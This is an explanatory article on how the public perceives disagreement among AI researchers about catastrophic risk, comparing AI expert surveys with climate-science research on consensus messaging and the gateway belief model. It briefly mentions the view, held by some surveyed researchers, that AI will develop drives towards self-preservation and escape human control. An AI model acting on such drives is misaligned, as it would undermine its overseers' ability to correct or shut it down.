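# How the public perceives disagreement among AI experts, and how disclosure affects that perception

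## What AI experts disagree about and what the public can see of it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous advanced systems will be, how soon they will arrive and how fast companies should build them. Few people outside the field can judge these questions for themselves. Most rely on what the experts seem to think, which they piece together from news stories, interviews, open letters, resignations and the occasional survey. The accuracy of that picture depends partly on science communication and partly on disclosure, meaning which experts speak, which keep quiet and what their employers let them publish. Research on science communication has dealt mainly with climate change and health, and there is still little direct evidence about AI.

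Five steps lie between an expert's opinion and a stranger's:

1. the expert's private judgement;
2. what the expert says about it;
3. what companies, journals and news outlets publish and report;
4. the share of experts that an observer thinks agree;
5. the observer's own belief.

*Expert consensus* here means the share of relevant experts who privately hold a given view, so it can be low. *Perceived consensus* is what an observer believes that share to be. A *consensus message* is a statement telling an audience how many experts agree, such as "97% of climate scientists". According to the gateway belief model, a theory from science communication, changing perceived consensus changes people's own beliefs, which in turn changes their support for action.

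An observer's belief about expert opinion can change even when the experts' judgements do not. In a hypothetical field of a hundred researchers, fifty think AI could well cause a catastrophe. A newspaper interviews one worried researcher and one unworried one, and a reader correctly guesses that the field is evenly split. Later that week, a worried researcher resigns and posts a warning, four colleagues post their agreement, and the unworried fifty say nothing. The reader now guesses that eighty or ninety of the hundred are worried, and starts to worry too, although no researcher has changed their mind. If the worried researchers' employers had forbidden them to talk, the reader could have underestimated their number by just as much.

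Distortion can begin before any journalist is involved. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, one of the *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and express fear in private. This is one person's testimony, but if it is right, even accurate reporting would convey a milder view than these people hold.

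### What researchers say when someone asks them

Surveys give the closest available view of what AI experts privately think. Journalists most often quote the one from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered the latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, but the public didn't see the results until September 2026.

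Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the survey's methods and results. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. In the question that made headlines, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

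Of the researchers surveyed, 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research. But when asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and only a third chose a slower pace, so a fair number must see a substantial risk and still not want to slow down. People who hear that "over half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe" would therefore be wrong to conclude that over half want slower development.

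*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on what separates worried researchers from unworried ones. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and the ratings fell into two clusters. One reflects the view that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other reflects the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

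The respondents who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Some 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with quite different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. It may, but the data are equally consistent with people who are already worried choosing to read the safety literature. The sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field's clusters are groups of beliefs, formed by linking statements whose correlation reached 0.25, and with a threshold that low, many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

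Field reports in the abstract that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the figure in the results table is 77%). Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These percentages add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want competent people working on it. That position is hard to convey in a news story that contrasts one alarmed scientist with one calm one.

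### The objection to asking for probabilities

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts has been asking the wrong kind of question. They say that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future and fixes in advance which danger matters, and so hides how varied and uncertain the field is. A respondent who thinks the real danger is surveillance or unemployment still has to give a probability of extinction, and that probability is what gets reported.

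The University College London team surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, as an open-ended question, what one thing worried them most about AI. It analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 3,700 of which included an answer to this question. No answer dominated. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1% and existential risk in 3.4%. The coders counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, so the share of worries about AI escaping human control is somewhat larger than the 3% in the abstract, but still small.

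O'Donovan and colleagues contrast AI Impacts' approach with a survey that asked 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about points they felt the public debate was getting wrong. In that survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across the board, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. A reader who knew only the AAAI result would picture a sober profession that is sceptical of the companies' promises, rather than the frightened one that the AI Impacts result suggests.

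Both findings can be true of the same people, because a researcher can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts' own respondents show this pattern. According to Portfolio, 83% of them said they were substantially or extremely concerned that AI makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. So the London team is right that the extinction question, reported alone, gives a lopsided idea of what worries researchers. But the team's 3% is not evidence that the other 97% think the risk is negligible, and a headline that used it that way would mislead at least as badly.

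In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends probability questions but does not think the forecasts are very reliable. Even rough guesses are enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that claim were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to relax.

### Why there is no 97% for AI

The climate figure works as a consensus message because it gives the share of experts who agree with a single proposition, that human activity is warming the climate, and because it is reasonably clear whose opinion counts. AI currently has no comparable figure for a single proposition, and it is not clear whose opinion should count.

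Surveys of AI experts differ in whom they include. AI Impacts polled people who had published at six venues. The London team polled people who had written preprints, including scientists from other disciplines who only apply AI tools. Field also included doctoral students and safety specialists. When asked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry respondents 3.6, so doubling the number of safety researchers in the sample would change the overall "expert view". Safety researchers should arguably count for more because they have studied the question, or for less because few people go into the work without already believing in the danger.

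Staff at frontier labs see the newest systems first, but they are the hardest experts to survey. They publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, and AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents them, as Portfolio notes. The public instead hears from those who volunteer to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade says the sample is not representative, because it recruited through its own contacts and the people who agreed were those with something to say.

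In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to sell their products. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, and cites the 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Their answers show that worry is common outside the companies, but not that the two groups are equally worried, because nobody has put the same question to a representative sample of lab staff.

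Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the published median is too high, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar suspicion about the 2023 survey. Grace has a good reply for that year. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group. Activists were evidently not driving the result. But this last piece of evidence makes the defence slightly awkward, because if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same number as everyone else, the number may not depend much on expertise.

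The rival survey has the same problem. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%, while the London team reports 7.6%. Both are correct, but they count different groups. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4%) were included in the analysis.

The worst difficulty is that "a 10% chance" has circulated in 2026 as the experts' estimate of at least three different things. The median respondent to AI Impacts gave it as the chance of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, with no date. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at "greater than 10%", but the summary at the top of the article has "this decade", which is several years shorter. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that a panel of more than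 270 experts gave a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if no further safeguards are introduced. A reader who sees all three will probably think they independently confirm one estimate.

Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Wording affects answers about timing even more. In 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, although the two outcomes sound nearly the same.

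Even when the survey question is fixed, whoever reports the answers has to choose a cutoff. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes the quartiles from the 2024 survey, which were 1%, 10% and 25%. From these, one can write either "three quarters of AI researchers see at least a 1% chance of extinction or similar disaster" or "three quarters of AI researchers put the chance at 25% or lower". Both are accurate consensus messages, but they would leave readers with quite different impressions.

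Hanania, a political commentator, concludes from the spread that the field "can't agree on anything", and that outsiders therefore have no consensus to rely on. That seems fair for the probability of disaster, but it goes too far for the field as a whole, given the 72% who want more safety research and Field's 77%. Majorities agree on what deserves attention, but not on how likely disaster is or on pace.

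All of these numbers are also getting old. The median chance of catastrophe doubled between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, and AI has advanced a lot since. Alexander guesses that a new survey would show more concern. The newest figures come from a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, close to AI Impacts' 34%, but a news site's own poll of so few people can't establish whether opinion has changed. About 22% said that AGI already exists and 52% that it still needs a fundamental breakthrough, so researchers still don't agree on what the term means.

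### Experts against experts, and experts against the public

News coverage often conflates disagreement among AI experts with disagreement between experts and the public. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a comparison of 1,013 AI experts with US adults in general. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the adults. That 39-point gap is between experts and the public, but the experts also disagreed among themselves, since 44% of them did not give that answer. The two groups were closer on regulation, and both wanted more of it.

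British figures show the same pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the UK public in an official survey from 2023. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed mainly about the benefits.

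The public expects less progress in AI than experts do, and less good from it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* recorded when each group expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, and the median member of the public gave 2037.

Some researchers are both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The experts the public knows by name tend to have less mixed views. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Someone who has heard only from those two would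 know that experts disagree, but not that half of those surveyed gave estimates between 1% and 25%.

None of these comparisons measures perceived consensus. Pew's two percentages show what experts believe and what the public believes. The polls of September 2026 also asked about people's own beliefs. For example, the one in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) asked Americans how likely they thought it was that AI would destroy humanity. A person can know how experts are divided and disagree with most of them, or share the majority's view while thinking that few experts hold it. To distinguish these cases, a pollster has to ask people how many AI experts they think hold the view.

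## How reports of expert agreement and disagreement change belief

Climate psychologists have asked people about expert agreement for more than a decade. In a typical experiment, participants guess what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are warming the planet. Some then read the true figure, and everyone answers a second round of questions so that researchers can see which other opinions changed along with the guess. Most of these experiments took place in the United States. The closest evidence on AI comes from two experiments about its benefits and a survey of people who attended a lecture about its dangers.

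### The steps of the gateway belief model

According to the gateway belief model, a consensus message first raises people's estimate of how many experts agree. Because people tend to assume that experts who agree are right, they become more certain of the fact in question. Greater certainty makes them more worried, and greater worry makes them more willing to support action. Each change should be smaller than the one before, because the message states only what scientists think and readers must infer the rest. Perceived consensus is called a "gateway" because it is supposed to be easy to change. For example, a conservative who doubts climate change can accept that most climate scientists believe in it without conceding much.

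van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, gave the model its first experimental test. At the start and end of an online survey, 1,104 Americans estimated the scientific consensus and rated their own views on climate change from 0 to 100. In between, most of them saw some version of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group saw none. Across the whole sample, the average estimate of the consensus rose from 67% to 80%. Belief that climate change is happening and belief that humans cause it each rose by about 4 points, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7.

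These before-and-after gains include the control group, so they can't all be attributed to the message. The researchers' statistical model is a better guide, since it estimates the strength of each step. Compared with the control group, people who saw the message raised their estimate of the consensus by 12.8 points. Each extra point of perceived consensus was associated with 0.12 points more belief that the climate is changing, 0.15 points more belief that humans are responsible and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08 points more. Across all the paths combined, a 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus corresponds to a rise of 1.5 to 2 points in each belief, a little over 1 point in worry and about half a point in support, on a 100-point scale.

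Only the first step was a randomised comparison, because the researchers chose at random who saw the message but not who became more worried. In the later steps, people who changed one answer tended to change another. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if some participants were more willing than others to move every slider after reading something that sounded official.

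Four years later, three of the same researchers ran a much larger version of the study, reported in *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019). They split 6,301 Americans evenly between a message group and a control group. To hide the study's purpose, they also asked participants about drink-driving rules and the Apple Watch. They told the message group that a computer would pick a statement at random from a database of media quotes, but it always showed "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening". After some questions about the new *Star Wars* film, everyone gave their views on climate again.

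Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 percentage points in the message group and 0.6 in the control group. On the other questions, which used seven-point scales, the message group moved further than the control group by 0.13 points on whether warming is happening, 0.20 on whether humans cause it, 0.10 on worry and 0.08 on support for action. All of the differences were statistically significant. Conservatives began with a lower estimate of the consensus than liberals (62% against 76%) and raised it by more, but their own beliefs about the climate did not reliably change more than liberals' did.

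### How much survives each step

Researchers compare experiments that use different scales by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a result of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 randomised experiments in this way, 33 on climate change, eight on genetically modified food and two on vaccination. Their analysis was preregistered, meaning that they had published their plan before carrying it out. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, then tried the 97% message on people from six continents. Their full sample was 10,527, about a third of whom saw the plain message and a third a control text. The table sets both beside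 the US replication.

| Standardised effect on | US replication, 2019 | 43 pooled experiments, 2022 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.12 (all factual beliefs) | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | included above | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | not pooled | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | not pooled | 0.02 |

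The effect on personal belief is roughly a fifth as large as the effect on perceived consensus, and the effect on support for action is a tenth as large or less. An effect of 0.12 means that the average person who has read the message believes the claim more firmly than about 55% of those who have not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. In the 27-country test, the corresponding figure for support for action is 51%, and Većkalov and colleagues conclude that the data weakly favour no direct effect.

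The first column looks stronger than the others partly because van der Linden and colleagues divided by the spread in how much people *changed*, which is narrower than the spread in what people think. Dividing by the wider spread instead lowers the figures for worry and support to about 0.05 each, close to the 27-country figures.

The 27-country test may understate the effect. It used convenience samples recruited largely through social media, two-thirds of participants had a degree, and the average estimate of the consensus was already 85% before they saw anything, which left little room for improvement. The pooled figure, by contrast, may be too high, because the seven preregistered experiments on belief in van Stekelenburg and colleagues' collection averaged 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero, against 0.13 for the rest. Asking people for their views beforehand may also inflate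 the effect. In at least one experiment, leaving out those questions made the overall effect on climate attitudes too small to detect.

In the pooled results, the effect on perceived consensus varied enormously between experiments, while the effect on belief hardly varied. If people changed their beliefs only because they had changed their estimate of the consensus, the experiments that moved the estimate most should have moved belief most, and the effects on belief should have varied more than they did. This doesn't refute the model, since the expected variation is small in any case, but it suggests that perceived consensus may explain less of the change in belief than the model assumes.

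Tests of the whole chain have supported the model more strongly. Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found significant increases at every step, including support for action. This is compatible with the figures in the table, because with enough participants even a very small effect becomes statistically significant. Results outside the United States are more mixed. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication with 1,506 people in China, confirmed only some of the intermediate steps, though it found that the message raised support for action. Two German studies, which Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) review in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, found that the message improved people's estimates of the consensus but left their other climate attitudes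 largely unchanged. Germans already believed in human-caused climate change more than Americans did, so there were fewer people to persuade.

### The decade in which opinion did not move

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has long doubted that reports of expert consensus change belief outside the laboratory. Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018) summarise his argument in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*. Between 2003 and 2013, six studies measured the scientific consensus about climate change, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* brought the subject to a mass audience. Yet over those ten years the US public became no more convinced that humans were warming the planet. Kahan reasoned that public opinion should have changed if consensus messages worked as well outside experiments as they do in them.

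Van der Linden and colleagues replied in 2015 that the message had never reached the public. Only 12% of Americans thought that 90% or more of scientists agreed, and opponents of climate policy had spent those years telling people that scientists were divided. Harris and colleagues add that belief in human-caused warming has risen since 2010.

The first reply answers the claim that consensus messages have no effect on people, because a message can't change the minds of people who never took it in. It is a weaker defence of consensus messages as a strategy. Competing claims and inattention are normal in public debate, so a message that doesn't get past them in ten years has failed for the purposes of anyone planning a campaign. The rise since 2010 is weak evidence for either side, because much else changed in those years.

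Kahan's second criticism came from reanalysing the original experiment's data. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) reported that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original paper had reported the before-and-after gains and the steps of the model, but not this simpler comparison. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message did directly affect key beliefs, and that the model had only ever predicted an indirect effect on support.

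The 2019 replication more or less settles this part of the dispute by showing that the effect exists, at least in the United States. The first experiment, with 1,104 people and a small control group, was too small to detect an effect of half a point in a hundred directly. With 6,301 people and equal groups, van der Linden and colleagues found a direct effect on support of 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. But Kahan had also said that the groups in the first experiment did not differ in practical terms, and an effect of 0.08 points does little to answer that objection.

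Supporters of consensus messages say that these experiments show people a single sentence once, whereas a campaign would repeat it. Većkalov and colleagues are cautious about how much repetition would add. Their participants changed their beliefs less if they already knew the message, which suggests diminishing returns, although people seem to remember the figure for days or weeks. Repetition might have more effect where people also keep hearing the opposite.

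### The experiments on AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI. In two preregistered experiments, messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The effect worked more through beliefs when scientists seemed poor at working together, and more through hope when they seemed good at it.

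The abstract describes the gains in support as indirect, so the argument between Kahan and van der Linden applies here too. A message can have an indirect effect even if overall support differs little or not at all between people who saw it and people who did not.

More importantly, both experiments were about agreement on AI that benefits society. They suggest that people will use expert consensus as a guide to a subject as new as AI, but neither tested the effect of a warning. There seems to be no published experiment in which people learn how many AI experts fear a catastrophe, or how many want more safety research, and then report their own beliefs.

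It would be risky to fill the gap with the climate results, because the levels of agreement are so different. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues counted a message that gave a percentage as a consensus message only if at least 82% of scientists agreed. In AI Impacts' latest survey, smaller majorities favored more safety research (72%) and saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe (51%). Većkalov and colleagues have some evidence that a lower figure persuades less. They told one group of participants that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, in addition to giving them the 97% figure. Adding the 88% figure did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. The researchers suggest that this may be because participants had already guessed 84%, or because 88% is not high enough to convince people.

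Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for AI. A consensus message moves people's estimates towards the number it states. In the 27-country test, 72% of participants had guessed below the 97% figure, so the message pushed most estimates up. Nobody has established what the public guesses about AI researchers. AI Impacts' median of 10% could reassure people who think most researchers expect a catastrophe, but alarm those who think only a few eccentrics worry.

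In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case made in the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for another 35 minutes and took questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded.

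The average estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Većkalov and colleagues similarly found that the people least familiar with the message about climate responded to it most.

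The survey is weak evidence about persuasion. It had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in an evening. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the 180 people present answered both times. Respondents filled in the second form just after hearing one of the paper's two authors argue for a high number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations and note that anonymous polling reduces social pressure but doesn't remove it.

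The survey also can't show whether perceived consensus affected the audience's answers, because nobody asked what they thought other experts believed. They heard one expert's reasons and may have responded to either the reasons or the expert. Before Soares spoke, their median answer was already between 40% and 60%, while the median AI researcher had said 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The wording differed a little, and AI had advanced since. Still, if the gateway belief model holds for AI, the audience would probably have lowered their estimates on hearing the researchers' median that evening.

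### What a little dissent does

For most questions about AI risk, an accurate report will say that experts disagree. Climate research has also examined how reports of disagreement affect belief, though usually with dissent that is rare, exaggerated or made up.

Aklin and Urpelainen studied the effect of small amounts of disagreement in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014). According to Logemann and colleagues' account of the study, people supported environmental policy less when they heard that 80% of scientists agreed than when they heard that 98% did.

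Harris and colleagues offer a possible explanation from research on gambling. When people read a description of a bet, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If they treat expert opinion the same way, they give too much weight to the 3% of climate scientists who disagree. In an earlier experiment that Harris and colleagues cite, participants who read that 97 out of 100 climate experts agreed then estimated the consensus at 88% on average. With bets, the bias tends to reverse when people experience the outcomes one at a time instead of reading a percentage. Harris and colleagues therefore showed some participants a series of silhouettes, each representing an expert who agreed or disagreed with a claim. This worked better than a plain percentage in only one of their two experiments, so the method is unproven, and the explanation may be too.

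A less psychological explanation is that 80% agreement means ten times as many dissenters as 98%. A reader who wonders whether the majority could be wrong has some reason to consider that, so a drop in support is not by itself a mistake. Whether the drop is too large depends on how good the dissenters' reasons are, which readers can't tell from the percentage.

Logemann and colleagues tested the gateway belief model in reverse, asking whether lowering perceived consensus also weakens belief, worry and support for action. They reanalysed two US experiments that used the Oregon petition, a piece of misinformation which claims that more than 31,000 American scientists deny human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, with 755 participants, those who saw the petition afterwards put the consensus at 63%, against 72% in the control group. They were also slightly less sure that climate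 change is happening and that humans cause it, slightly less worried, and less supportive of action by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants had seen the 97% message a week before half of them saw the petition. The petition still lowered perceived consensus, from 90% to 83%, and belief that climate change is happening, but it had no significant effect on belief in human causation, worry or support for action. The earlier message may have protected participants, but the experiment was also too small to detect modest effects.

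The petition lowered support by 0.2 points, more than twice the gain that the 97% message produced in the 2019 replication, even though the petition shifted perceived consensus by less. This may mean that doubt is easier to spread than conviction. But the two samples differed, and people who saw the petition, unlike those given only a number, also learned that thousands of scientists had cared enough to sign it. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, mention that experiments have also lowered perceived consensus with claims by sceptic organisations, a conspiracy video, and falsely balanced news reports, which give sceptics more space than their numbers warrant.

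In all these cases researchers could treat the lower estimate as an error, because they knew that nearly all climate scientists agree. They often can't do that with AI; for example, a reader who concludes from the news that AI researchers are deeply divided over the probability of extinction is right.

Expert disagreement about climate makes people less worried, but it's not clear that disagreement about AI would do the same. Climate scientists agree that there is a danger, so dissent makes the danger seem less certain. Experts agree that vaccines and genetically modified food are safe, so dissent gives people a reason to be afraid. AI researchers haven't agreed either that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. People who assume that new technology is safe until proven otherwise may take their disagreement as a reason to relax, while people who assume the opposite may take it as a reason to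 stop AI development. No experiment seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

Experts can be uncertain without disagreeing, and the difference matters to audiences. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice sorted the experiments on scientific uncertainty by what kind the audience had heard about. They distinguished four kinds:

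- gaps in what scientists know;
- imprecise measurements and estimates, which scientists often express as a range or a probability;
- the general fact that all scientific knowledge is provisional;
- disagreement among experts, or evidence that conflicts.

Disagreement was the kind of uncertainty that most often had bad effects, such as lower trust or weaker belief. Ranges and probabilities mostly did no harm and sometimes helped. The experiments on the other two kinds were too few or too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion.

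Pooled experiments from before and after that review support the finding about disagreement in part. Together they show that hearing about it makes people's attitudes less favourable by about 0.12 standard deviations, the same size as the gain in belief from a consensus message. It has no reliable effect on how credible people find the information or its source. The experiments behind the first figure number only ten, and its margin of error almost reaches zero. (What happens when scientists openly admit gaps and margins of error is a separate matter, which belongs with ways of reporting disagreement.)

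The effect of reported disagreement may also depend on the topic. In an earlier experiment, Gustafson and Rice found that it had negative effects for climate change but not for genetically modified organisms. AI is more like genetically modified organisms, because it is a technology with products to sell rather than a hazard that scientists discovered. In the pooled experiments, scientific uncertainty of all kinds slightly lowered credibility on health topics but not on environmental or technological ones. Its effect on attitudes did not reliably differ by topic, so there is only weak evidence that AI would be an exception.

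This distinction matters for how journalists report surveys of AI researchers. The same survey can be reported as "the median researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe", which expresses uncertainty as a probability, or as "researchers' estimates run from near zero to near certainty", which describes a dispute. If the pattern Gustafson and Rice found holds for AI, the second version would have a more negative effect on readers. But the first sounds like the settled judgement of a profession, when the quartiles of 1% and 25% show that researchers disagree.

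### Incompetence, bias or a hard question

How people respond to a dispute among experts should depend on why they think the experts disagree. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues asked members of the public what they thought caused such disputes. Their answers fell into three broad groups. Some blamed the experts' incompetence, some blamed financial or ideological bias, and others thought the world was too complex or random for anyone to forecast with confidence.

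People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to attribute expert disagreement to incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect bias. The better educated, and those who scored highest on tests of cognitive ability, most often said the question was hard. Dieckmann and colleagues observe that people's explanations were coherent but possibly too narrow, since a dispute can have several causes at once.

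The dispute over AI risk surely has several causes. The future of a technology that doesn't exist yet is hard to forecast, some of the forecasters have a financial stake in it, and Field's survey found that many of them have barely heard of the concepts that the worried side relies on. People who settle on just one of these causes will draw very different conclusions from the same report of disagreement, depending on which one they choose. If they blame bias, they can ignore the experts they distrust and keep the rest. If they blame incompetence, they can ignore all of them. Only people who think the question is hard have to treat the disagreement as a sign that the answer is not yet known.

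*Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that messages about agreement among climate scientists lead people to guess at the scientists' skill and motives, as Dieckmann's respondents did when explaining disputes. People who suspect AI researchers of promoting their own products could therefore read even a 97% consensus as evidence that nearly all the researchers have products to sell.

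## How people judge whether expert agreement can be trusted

Nearly all the experts in a field may agree because the evidence has convinced them, or because they depend on the same funders, defer to the same senior colleagues or fear for their careers if they object. An outsider sees the same percentage either way, and needs some idea of how skilled and honest the experts are to decide how much weight to give it. The percentage is itself one of the few clues to this, so people who hear a consensus message can use it to judge the experts as well as the issue. For example, if ten out of ten doctors recommend the same drug, a patient could infer that the doctors are good at their job or that the manufacturer has influenced them all.

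### What agreement suggests about the experts

Orchinik and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists*, measured both kinds of learning for climate change. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine a survey in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed in human-caused climate change. They also rated the skill and bias of the scientists on each side. Skill meant the chance that an unbiased scientist could work out the truth, and bias meant the chance that a scientist would take a position regardless of the evidence.

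Among the 847 people in the control group, who read nothing else about the scientists, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement, or about 12 points over the whole range from 50% to 99%. For each extra percentage point of agreement, ratings of the majority's skill rose by 0.15 points and ratings of its bias by 0.11. It makes sense that both ratings rose, because either skill or bias could bring a field to 99% agreement, whereas an evenly split field probably has little of either.

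Responses varied a lot around these averages. For about a quarter of participants, belief tended to fall as agreement rose. The share who lowered their belief from one level of agreement to the next was 42% between 50% and 75%, 42% between 75% and 90%, 49% between 90% and 97%, and 54% between 97% and 99%.

Some people probably find 99% agreement too good to be true, but these results don't show that over half do. Two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point on average, and people don't place a slider that precisely, so small random changes would lead nearly half of them to give a lower answer. Anyone who had already answered 100 could not go higher. Also, 42% lowered their belief when agreement rose from 50% to 75%, where suspicion of near-unanimity can't be the reason.

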